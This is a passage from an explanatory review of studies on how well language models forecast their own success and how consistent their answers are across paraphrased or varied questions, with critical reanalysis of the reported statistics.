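| Drawings (20) | 164 people | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | 110 people | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
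| University (30) | 110 people | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

The models' forecasts were too high in eight of the ten cases, and both exceptions were Claude Sonnet models. Gemini's forecast for the drawing game was the most extreme. It predicted that it would identify ten of the twenty sketches, identified about one, and estimated after the test that it had identified fourteen. Given that score, it had probably failed most or all of the five practice sketches before making its forecast, and the researchers had shown it the right answers to those.

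People's average estimate fell after every test, while the models' average rose in eight cases and fell only for Haiku. The university's article, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. But measured by the average distance between estimate and score, Haiku improved on both trivia tests, and people improved clearly only on the drawings. On the first trivia test, people scored 11.5, but their average estimate dropped below 11, the score that guessing would earn. Sonnet also improved on that test, but perhaps not because it had learned anything. Its estimate rose by about one question on both tests, which moved it closer to the true score on the first and past it on the second.

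An accurate forecast doesn't have to come from self-knowledge either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's forecasts for the university test missed its score by only 1.1 questions on average, the best result of any participant. But the Sonnet models forecast about the same score on both trivia tests, 64% and 63%, while they actually scored 73% and 64%. Always predicting a little under two thirds would have done just as well. On the university test, Sonnet's confidence in individual answers had an AUROC of 0.52, so it predicted its total accurately even though its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

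In the other two studies, participants predicted American football games and the 2024 Oscars. They estimated their totals only after making their picks, so these studies can't show whether a forecast improves with experience. ChatGPT-3.5 picked 66.4% of football winners and estimated 67.1%, while Google's Bard picked 56.7% and estimated 65.7%. For the Oscars, Gemini 1.0 Ultra averaged 6.13 correct categories out of nine and its average estimate was also 6.13, although its individual estimates were off by 0.8 on average. Each model had only nine to fifteen runs. The football study had new games every week, but in the other four studies each model's repeated runs drew on the same small set of items, so we can't infer much from even 100 runs about how a model would do on other questions.

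### Estimating a score without answering

In the Carnegie Mellon tests, the model gave its estimate after a test in the same conversation as its forecast, so the forecast may have influenced the estimate. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked for the forecast and the answers in separate prompts. In one, they showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly. In the other, they asked for the answers, which they used to calculate accuracy. They call this method answer-free confidence estimation.

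They tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, at high-school, college and expert level. For comparison, they asked each model how confident it was in each answer and, after it had answered all ten questions, what it thought its total score was. The table shows the calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level.

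| Model | Confidence with each answer | Total out of ten, after answering | Total out of ten, without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison, because both prompts ask for a total out of ten. All three models were better calibrated when they didn't answer first. The paper's column of averages seems to have the Claude and GPT-4o figures swapped. It lists a 58% reduction for GPT-4o from the first column to the last, but the results by subject give 58% for Claude and 43% for GPT-4o.

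The benefit came from the hard questions. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's calibration error was 31 points when it answered first and 16 when it didn't. On college biology, where Claude and Llama answer about 90% of questions correctly, Claude's error rose from 4 points when it gave a confidence with each answer to 17 when it gave no answers, and Llama's rose from 1 to 17. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can cause underconfidence on easy tasks, so some of the improvement on hard questions may simply reflect lower confidence overall. GPT-4o's forecasts followed its accuracy more closely with the new method, but the other two models' forecasts stayed fairly flat.

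A smaller test with GPT-4o used 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are difficult for models. GPT-4o got 36% right. It estimated its accuracy at 78% after answering, which was 42 points too high, and at 25% without answering, which was 11 points too low. The paper reports an expected calibration error of 6 points for the second case. That is inconsistent with the other figures, because expected calibration error is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

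Xu and colleagues suggest that the estimate rises after answering because producing facts takes over the model's processing, so the model falls back on a typical confidence figure, but they didn't test this. Another of their experiments gives a reason to doubt that the forecasts measure ability very directly. A model's forecast went up when they told it to play an expert and down when they told it to play a layperson, though its accuracy hardly changed. The method also produces one figure for ten questions, so a user can't use it to decide which of the ten answers to check.

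### Two debaters who both expect to win

All the studies so far need an answer key. A debate with one winner and one loser doesn't. If debater A has a chance p of winning, debater B's chance is 1 − p. Suppose that they claim chances of a and b. Their overestimates add up to

(a − p) + (b − (1 − p)) = a + b − 1.

The unknown p cancels out, so nobody has to judge who debated better. If both debaters claim 0.73, they have overestimated by a total of 0.46, or an average of 0.23 each.

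Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, tested ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models held three-round debates on six policy motions, with 60 debates in each of four settings. After each of its speeches, a model rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Its opponent saw this rating in only one of the settings. Each model gave its first rating after writing its opening speech but before seeing its opponent's, so that rating is not purely a forecast.

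| Setting | After opening (%) | After rebuttal (%) | After closing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Two copies, each told its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Two copies, with figures visible to both | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

Half of all debaters win, so the average estimate should be 50% in every cell. Stronger models can reasonably give estimates above 50%, but weaker ones should then give estimates below it. Seeing the opponent's arguments should raise some estimates and lower others, without raising the average. Yet the average rose in all four settings, even when the prompt gave the models the correct figure. Human debaters also start out too confident. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study by Meer and Van Wesep in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, though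 the students' estimates varied much more than the models'.

By the end of 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this mathematically impossible, which is slightly too strong. Two debaters with the same information can't both be right to claim more than a 50% chance, but both can be well calibrated over many debates if they have different information. Suppose each debater writes a strong speech half the time, a strong speech always beats a weak one, and each side wins half the time when the speeches are equal. A debater who knows only that its own speech is strong should claim 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. In a quarter of debates, both will claim this. In another quarter, both will have weak speeches and should claim 25%.

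Calibrated debaters, however, could both claim 75% or more in at most a third of debates, far below 61.7%. Among calibrated claims of 75% or more, there must be at least three winners for every loser. A debate in which both sides make such a claim adds one winner and one loser, so for each one there must be at least two other debates in which only the winner made such a claim.

One weakness of the study is that the prompt called the figure a bet and told models to think of it in dollars, so a model might have taken it as an amount to stake instead of a probability. This probably explains little of the result. In the debates between different models, models sometimes gave their own numerical estimate in their private explanations, and these estimates disagreed with the bet only 9% of the time.

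### Forecasts before coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) includes a programming test of the newest models in the four studies. The December 2025 paper extends initial findings that the three researchers had posted online earlier that year. They gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python tasks from a benchmark called BigCodeBench. One prompt told the model to estimate its chance of solving the task in a single attempt, without solving it, and warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a costly mistake. A separate prompt had the model attempt the task.

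A reasoning model can work out the whole solution in its hidden reasoning before it forecasts whether it will succeed. The researchers switched reasoning off to prevent this, so their results for these short tasks don't show how well a reasoning model would forecast if it could think first.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most still distinguished solvable from unsolvable tasks better than chance. Within the Llama and GPT families, more capable models weren't generally better at this. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and discriminated better, although most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models. Each task had only one scored attempt, so even predictions that exactly matched a model's success rate on every task would not reach an AUROC of 1 unless all those rates were 0 or 1.

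### Whether failure changes the forecast

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from their mistakes by offering them a series of nine contracts. Each was a BigCodeBench task that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and chose whether to accept. If it accepted, it attempted the task and received the result. Its earlier decisions and results stayed in the conversation.

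For most of the models, the researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 2^9 = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so half the tasks overall were solvable. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would therefore break even on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

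By the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%, but some models had become much more selective. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets.

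The successful models earned more mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their ability to tell solvable from unsolvable tasks improved only slightly. To maximize average profit when gains and losses are equal, a model should accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. The models' decisions fitted a higher threshold, so they were risk-averse. If a model accepts only at 80% or above, for example, a drop in its forecast from 82% to 78% makes it decline.

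It is unclear how much of this counts as learning from failure. The instructions told the model that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that it should be more judicious afterwards, so a model could become more selective just by following them. But they also make it more striking that GPT-4.1 hardly changed and that no model's average forecast fell to 50%.

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in real software. After every tool call, such as running a command, the model estimated its chance of eventual success, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its solution. The models could reason in this experiment because the tasks are too long to solve in hidden reasoning before the first forecast.

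All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o grew substantially less overconfident. Sonnet's confidence at first rose quickly on tasks it went on to solve, which improved discrimination. Its confidence then rose slowly on tasks it went on to fail, and discrimination fell below its starting level. The reasoning models did no better than the others. Tests that wrongly reject good solutions would exaggerate the overconfidence, as wrong answer keys did on Humanity's Last Exam, but they wouldn't explain why the Sonnet models' overconfidence grew as they worked.

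### Asking before or after

Whether a model estimates its score before or after answering can change the estimate, but not always in the same direction. GPT-4o was in three of the four studies. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, its estimates were much lower without answers than with them. In the trivia tests, its estimates before and after were almost identical, and in a software task they were closer to its true success rate late in the task than at the start. Xu and colleagues may have found a large effect partly because they asked for the forecast in a separate conversation, while the other two studies asked for repeated estimates in one conversation.

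A finished answer can also help a model tell success from failure, even if it makes the model too confident overall. In the software experiment, four of the ten models made this distinction significantly better after submission than after the first tool call. All four were from OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. Asking a model beforehand might therefore work best for predicting its total score, while asking afterwards might work better for choosing which answers to check. No single study here tested both uses on the same models and questions.

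Most of the tested models are now old. The Carnegie Mellon tests covered models from ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Xu and colleagues mainly tested three models from 2024, and the models in the debates date from early 2025 or before. The newest models in the coding experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from late 2025. Both overestimated their success at coding, as earlier models had with drawings, trivia and science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more overconfident while it worked, as older models had during debates. The evidence that leaving out answers improves the forecasts is weaker, since it comes from one group's tests of 2024 models.

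The studies don't provide a standard correction to subtract from a forecast. GPT-4o's forecast was 15 percentage points too high on the first trivia test and 21 points too high on the second, although both tests had two-option questions and used the same procedure. None of the four studies used competition mathematics, where the right correction could be different.

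## 2025 to mid-2026: the same problem in different words and numbers

Most of the tests so far gave a model the same text on every attempt, but two people with the same problem rarely type the same words. Researchers alter problems in two ways. A paraphrase rewords the problem without changing its answer. For example, "How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5?" could become "Cross out every multiple of 2 and of 5 from 1 to 1,000. How many numbers are left?" The answer to both is 400. A variant keeps the method but changes the numbers, objects or layout, so the answer may change too. Replacing 5 with 3 in this example changes the answer to 333.

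If a model solves the original and fails a paraphrase, the cause must be the wording, chance or a mistake in the paraphrase. If it fails a variant, there are two other possible causes: the variant may be harder (the count for 2 and 3 needs rounding, while the count for 2 and 5 doesn't), or the model may have memorised the original answer. Tests of both kinds usually report strict accuracy, the share of problems that a model gets right in every version. This resembles pass^k, except that each attempt is at a different version of the problem.

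### Changed numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of variants, using new versions of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier paper as finding that small changes or irrelevant added clauses could make performance vary a lot. Benchmarks from 2025 apply the idea to harder mathematics.

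*UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 undergraduate problems from the researchers' university's online homework system, which gives students different numbers so that they can't copy. Each problem has three versions. The researchers call strict accuracy over the three versions "effective accuracy", and average accuracy minus effective accuracy the "reasoning gap". OpenAI's o1-mini did best of 23 models, with 68.0% average accuracy and 56.3% effective accuracy. GPT-4o scored 60.4% and 49.9%.

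The three versions were equally hard overall, since o1-mini's accuracy on each was within 0.1 points of 68%. The gap therefore comes from problems that it solved in only some versions. The researchers examined 100 problems on which o1-mini had failed at least one version, and it had failed all three versions of 56 of them. These figures imply that it solved every version of a little over half of all problems, no version of about a quarter, and only some versions of about a fifth.

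The paper treats a gap of zero as the mark of true reasoning, but a model that fails every question also has a gap of zero, and a model that uses the right method but sometimes makes arithmetic errors has a positive one. Calculation errors were the most common kind in the o1-mini sample. The researchers estimate that about 2.7% of the benchmark's questions are faulty. These questions don't cause the gap because, according to the researchers, no model solves them, so they lower average and effective accuracy equally.

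Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, turned problems from three American school competitions into templates. In one problem, two cyclists start towards each other from cities 45 miles apart, at 18 and 12 miles per hour, and the question is how far from the first city they meet. The answer is 27 miles. The template varies the first cyclist's speed x between 10 and 20 and sets the second's to 30 − x, so the answer becomes 45x/30. Most templates produce five versions. If a model solves version v in a share p_v of its attempts, its scores on a problem with K versions are

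loose score = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K) / K,

strict score = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_K.

The researchers estimate both by repeatedly picking one attempt at random for each version. With more draws, the estimates approach the values given by these formulas. The table shows results for the 2025 AIME.

| Model | Original problems (%) | Loose score (%) | Strict score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 32.7 | 30.3 | 17.1 |
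| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 |
| Seed-Thinking 1.6 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 82.6 | 75.7 | 61.6 |
| o4-mini-high | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 |

The paper's headline figures compare the first column with the last, and give average declines of 48% to 73% depending on the competition. That comparison exaggerates the effect of changing the numbers, because it also requires up to five successes instead of one. A model with a 40% chance of solving each of five versions would fall from 40% to about 1% even if the new numbers made no difference. The loose score gives a fairer comparison. On the 2024 AIME, Light-R1's loose score was 40.6%, against 40.8% on the original problems, while its strict score was 23.8%. The new numbers evidently had almost no effect on its average accuracy. To measure their effect on its consistency, the researchers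 would have needed to compare the strict score with the chance of solving the original five times in a row.

Some loose scores did fall sharply. Qwen2.5-MATH-7B solved 36.9% of the 2023 AMC problems but only 22.7% of their variants. The four strongest models in the table still solved at least 98% of these variants, so the variants can't be much harder for a capable solver, and memorisation is a plausible explanation for the smaller model's drop. Memorisation explains less of the drop on the 2025 AIME. The four strongest models, each from a different company, all lost between 6.3 and 6.9 points, and it would be a coincidence if they had all memorised the problems equally. Some variants may be harder, or the answer formulas, which the researchers derived by hand, may contain errors.

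### One question in about nine wordings

The most detailed of these paraphrase studies is by Faghih and colleagues (July 2026). They tested 13 models: four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini), two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 7B, and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from two factual sets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500.

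GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases. Each request included a hint about structure, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive, or about tone, such as formal or casual. The researchers then filtered the results in three steps:

1. They discarded a paraphrase if it shared 80% or more of its words with the original, measured against the shorter of the two texts.
2. They asked GPT-4.1 mini whether the two questions had the same meaning, and discarded the paraphrase if it answered no.
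3. They used a separate classifier to check that each question implied the other.

About eight paraphrases per GSM8K problem survived. Every model used greedy decoding, so that random sampling would not add variation.

The researchers define several measures over the wordings of a question. Say a model gets the original right, then one of four paraphrases right and the other three wrong. It counts as correct on the original wording and as correct in at least one wording, but not under strict accuracy. Its average accuracy over the five wordings is 0.4. Its majority result, the most frequent one across the wordings, is wrong. Because the majority result differs from the original one, the question counts towards the mismatch rate. It also counts towards the flip rate from right to wrong, which is the share of questions answered correctly in the original wording for which the majority result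 is wrong. The flip rate from wrong to right is the reverse. These are GPT-4.1's results:

| Measure (%) | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 38.3 | 76.3 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Average over wordings | 37.4 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Majority result | 38.4 | 75.1 | 93.6 | 90.9 |
| At least one wording | 49.2 | 85.7 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Every wording (strict) | 25.0 | 58.5 | 87.2 or 70.0 | 88.1 or 84.6 |
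| Mismatch rate | 13.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | 11.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Flip rate, wrong to right | 7.2 | 13.5 | 22.4 | 12.5 |

GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on GSM8K is uncertain because the paper gives 87.2% in one table and 70.0% in another. The lower figure is much more likely to be right. The paper reports that GPT-4.1 solved 96.5% of the problems in at least one wording and had mixed results on 26.5%, which leaves 70.0% solved in every wording. The set of tables with the higher figure also lists an impossible result for Qwen3 14B in reasoning mode on MATH-500. Its strict accuracy is given as 97.8% and its average accuracy as 97.4%, but a model can't be right in every wording more often than it is right on average. For the factual questions, the tables agree.

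GPT-4.1's strict accuracy of 70% means that its failures were concentrated on certain problems. If it had had an 89.7% chance of success on every wording of every problem, it would have solved only about 40% of the problems in every wording.

A stable total can hide changes in both directions. GPT-4.1 solved 912 of 970 GSM8K problems in the original wording and 908 by majority result. But the majority result was wrong on 17 problems the model had originally solved and right on 13 it had originally failed, so 30 results changed. The flip rate from wrong to right is high, at 13 of 58, but it is based on few problems.

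The paper's most striking example is Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, where accuracy was 16.9% both for the original wording and by majority, yet 23.1% of results changed. The factual tests have three possible results (correct, incorrect and not attempted). Based on the paper's flip rates, 22 questions went from correct to one of the other two results, and 22 went the opposite way. The remaining 45 or so, about half of the changes, were switches between answering incorrectly and declining to answer, which don't affect accuracy.

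Larger models were generally more stable. On GSM8K, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% for Qwen3 0.6B to 4.1% for Qwen3 32B. Reasoning mode also helped on some tests, raising Qwen3 32B's strict accuracy from 44% to 70% on TruthfulQA and, using the lower set of figures, from 77% to 94% on MATH-500. Reasoning can correct a misreading, but it can't supply a fact that the model doesn't have, and on SimpleQA reasoning mode raised the same model's mismatch rate from 15.0% to 20.5%.

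When a model answers a question correctly in at least one wording, Faghih and colleagues interpret this as knowledge that the model has but fails to retrieve reliably. They tried to recover it by having models paraphrase the question before answering. On SimpleQA, this increased the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but it also made most of them attempt more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its incorrect ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so the answers it gave were less likely to be right. GPT-4.1 improved slightly, from 39.4% to 41.8% correct, with almost no increase in errors.

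### Wording or chance

A model may fail a paraphrase because that wording is harder for it, or because it solves the problem only some of the time, whatever the wording. For example, one model might solve a problem 80% of the time in each of four wordings, while another always solves it in three of them but only 20% of the time in the fourth.

| Measure | Rates of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | Rates of 1, 1, 1, 0.2 |
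|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance of success in all four wordings | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Variance within wordings | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Variance between wordings | 0 | 0.12 |

The last two rows split the variation in the results into chance and the effect of wording. Write p_j for the success rate on wording j and p̄ for the average of these rates. If someone picks a wording at random and makes one attempt, the result (1 or 0) has a variance of p̄(1 − p̄), and

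p̄(1 − p̄) = the average of p_j(1 − p_j) + the variance of the p_j.

The first term is the variation within each wording, which would remain if everyone typed the same text, and the second is the variation between wordings. For the second model, three wordings have no internal variation and the fourth has 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the first term averages 0.04. The second term is (3 × 0.2² + 0.6²)/4 = 0.12.

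At a given average success rate, pass^k is higher when a model's success rates differ more between problems, but strict accuracy is lower when they differ more between wordings of the same problem. Strict accuracy falls because the product of several numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are equal.

Measuring the split requires several attempts at each wording. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of four wordings and succeeds 8, 7, 9 and 8 times. The observed rates differ, but they would differ somewhat by chance anyway. With n attempts at each of m wordings, an unbiased estimate of the variance between wordings is

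s² − (1/m) × Σ_j r_j(1 − r_j) / (n − 1),

where r_j is the observed rate for wording j and s² is the variance of these rates, calculated with m − 1 in the denominator. Here s² is 0.007 and the correction for chance is 0.017, so there is no sign of a wording effect. With 10, 10, 10 and 2 successes, s² is 0.16 and the correction is only 0.004, so the fourth wording clearly matters.

The formula doesn't work for n = 1, because a single attempt at each wording can't show how much the results vary by chance. Faghih and colleagues gave their models only one attempt at each wording. They argue that their setting removes random sampling, so any variation must come from the model, and they describe their test as complementary to pass@k. But Thinking Machines showed that the same prompt can still produce different text on a busy server. Even on a machine that always gives the same output for the same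 prompt, a new wording changes the token probabilities and can lead the model to a different solution. If a problem is borderline for the model, each paraphrase works much like another random attempt. The mixed results show that the answer changes with the text, but not that any particular wording is harder for the model.

Yao, Cheng and Tan ran each version more than once, at least with the smaller models, so their data could be used to separate chance from the effect of changing the numbers, but their published scores combine the two. Google DeepMind's November 2026 test also combines variants with repeated attempts.

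### Faulty paraphrases

If a paraphrase accidentally drops a condition, a model that reads it correctly will get a different answer and be marked wrong. Even a few such mistakes can greatly reduce strict accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's average accuracy was 4.3 points below its accuracy on the original wording. If 4.6% of the paraphrases had changed the answer, that would produce the whole gap even if GPT-4.1 were completely insensitive to wording. With about eight paraphrases per problem and the mistakes scattered at random, only 67% of problems would have no faulty paraphrase. GPT-4.1's strict accuracy would then be about 63%, lower than the 70% in the paper. Real mistakes probably cluster on problems that are hard to reword, which would reduce the effect.

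Five people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions. They agreed with the automatic filter on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs, the lowest rate of the four sets. Some of the disagreements may be over harmless differences in meaning, but 4.6% of the pairs could clearly be faulty.

Several results also suggest that some paraphrases were faulty. On GSM8K, all 13 models averaged 3.3 to 6.4 points lower across the wordings than on the original problems, although their original accuracy ranged from 63% to 95%. If sensitivity to wording were the main cause, the drop should shrink as models improve, as the mismatch rate does. The strongest models were less consistent on grade-school problems than on competition problems. Qwen3 8B in reasoning mode had a strict accuracy of 72.8% on GSM8K and 94.2% on MATH-500. The easier problems are unlikely to be harder for a model to understand, but a paraphraser has many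 more chances to lose a detail in a word problem about shopping than in an equation. MATH-500 problems may also have had fewer surviving paraphrases, which would make strict accuracy easier to achieve.

The same model solved all 137 of its MATH-500 problems in the original wording. It solved 94.2% of them in every paraphrase and had mixed results on 3.6%, which leaves three problems (2.2%) that it failed in every paraphrase. The figures for Qwen3 32B in reasoning mode also imply three such problems. These failures seem more likely to come from mistakes in rewording the problems or checking answers against the key than from a model's inability to solve a competition problem once it is reworded.

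Faghih and colleagues reply to this objection with a stricter filter. They kept a GSM8K paraphrase only if both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini judged it equivalent, which left an average of 7.3 paraphrases per problem. The second judge raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. They report that their conclusions did not change, which is right for weak models. The mismatch rate went from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B and from 17.7% to 18.8% for Qwen3 0.6B. For the strongest models, though, the rate fell considerably, from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, from 2.9% to 2.1% for GPT-4o, and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. Paraphrasing therefore exposes real inconsistency in small models, but the figures for strong models on GSM8K are probably too high.

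### More wordings and the ranking of models

Adding a wording can't raise strict accuracy, and it can't lower the rate of success in at least one wording. A model with a 95% chance of success on each wording has a strict accuracy of 81% with four wordings and 63% with nine. Faghih and colleagues say that because their set of paraphrases is limited, their results are a lower bound on the inconsistency users would meet. This is reasonable if the paraphrases are sound, but a strict accuracy still means little without the number of wordings. o1-mini's 56.3% over three versions and o4-mini-high's 76.7% over five wouldn't be comparable even if the problems were the same.

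Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, with 34 models and about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in science, reading, general knowledge and common sense. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options stayed the same. On average, models gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The models had to reply with only the number of an option, so these results are for answers without written reasoning.

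The number of different answers rose steadily as the researchers added paraphrases, and they took this as evidence that the paraphrases were sound. It is not good evidence, because adding another wording can't reduce the number of different answers to a question, and faulty paraphrases would increase it too. The researchers left manual checks of the paraphrases to future work.

Their results again show that consistency doesn't imply accuracy. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, and the researchers could not fully explain why the most consistent small models were so often wrong. One possible explanation is that some small models always chose the same option number, whatever the question, which would make them perfectly consistent across paraphrases but right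 only about a quarter of the time. In the accuracy table, four of the weakest models have the same scores as each other on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as they would if they all chose the same option number every time.

Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions, but their ranking hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so more than 95% of pairs kept their order if there were no ties. Faghih and colleagues also found that average accuracy over paraphrases closely followed accuracy on the original questions. In *UGMathBench*, ranking the 23 models by effective accuracy, a stricter measure, instead of average accuracy changes the order of only four of the 253 pairs, and the two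 models in each of those pairs are next to each other in the ranking.

Average accuracy in one wording is therefore usually enough to choose the best model, but it doesn't show how many problems that model will solve however users phrase them. GPT-4.1, for example, answered 76.3% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in the original wording but only 58.5% in every wording.

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. *UGMathBench* covers models from 2024 and earlier, and Lunardi and colleagues tested mostly open models from the same period. The strongest model in *VAR-MATH* is o4-mini-high, from April 2025. Faghih and colleagues published in 2026 but tested no Claude or Gemini models, and they used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini only to judge paraphrases. Their results suggest that newer models would be more consistent, since both size and reasoning mode usually helped. On GSM8K, however,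 a stronger model's strict accuracy might not be much higher, because it would still be marked wrong whenever a paraphrase changed the correct answer.

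## 2026: calibration tests of newer models

People tend to overestimate their results on difficult tasks and underestimate them on easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect (Moore and Healy, 2008). Humanity's Last Exam has no easy questions, so it can't show whether language models do the same.

Three studies from 2026 used easier or more varied questions, with differing results. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) found overconfidence in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found overconfidence on average but underconfidence on easy tests. On the ConfidenceBench test (ffrench-Constant and colleagues, 2026), one of the two best models was underconfident on every type of question.

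### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, meaning they recorded their planned analyses before running it. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Four of their six question sets are ordinary tests: BoolQ (true-or-false trivia), SciQ (science questions), SAT-EN (reading comprehension from a college admission test) and LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law-school admission test). They prompted each model to reason briefly, choose an answer and state its confidence. On multiple-choice questions, the model had to give a probability for every option, with the probabilities adding up to 1.

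For HaluEval, the researchers supplied an answer, told the model that the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. About half of these answers were deliberately wrong, so accuracy was fixed at 52.1%. The sixth set, LifeEval, asks about lifespans. The table averages the results over the eleven models.

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
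|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 995 | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5 |
| SAT-EN | 173 | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12 |
| BoolQ | 2,503 | 82.0 | 92.4 | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | 86 | 58.6 | 84.0 | +25 |
| LifeEval | 751 | 53.4 | 60.6 | +7 |
| HaluEval | 1,790 | 52.1 | 68.9 | +17 |

All eleven models except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident on both SciQ and SAT-EN. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on average on five of the six sets and less than 2 points overconfident on the sixth, HaluEval.

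Whether a test is hard depends on the model. On LSAT-AR, DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 95% to 97% of the puzzles right. The other seven models got 29% to 45% right, and all seven were overconfident, by 26 to 55 points. Among the four strong models, o3 was underconfident by 15 points and the other three were overconfident by less than 5. The LSAT-AR results are rough because the researchers kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which left 86 of 230.

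The paper's main result is that models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, an overconfidence of 9 points. Its tables for the separate sets imply lower averages, about 81% and 72% if every question counts equally, but the same 9-point gap. Without HaluEval, the gap shrinks to 6 points. HaluEval should arguably be left out because the models didn't produce the answers in it. They were told that they had, which may also have raised their confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models trust their own answers more than identical answers from a user.

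### The same model on two mixes of questions

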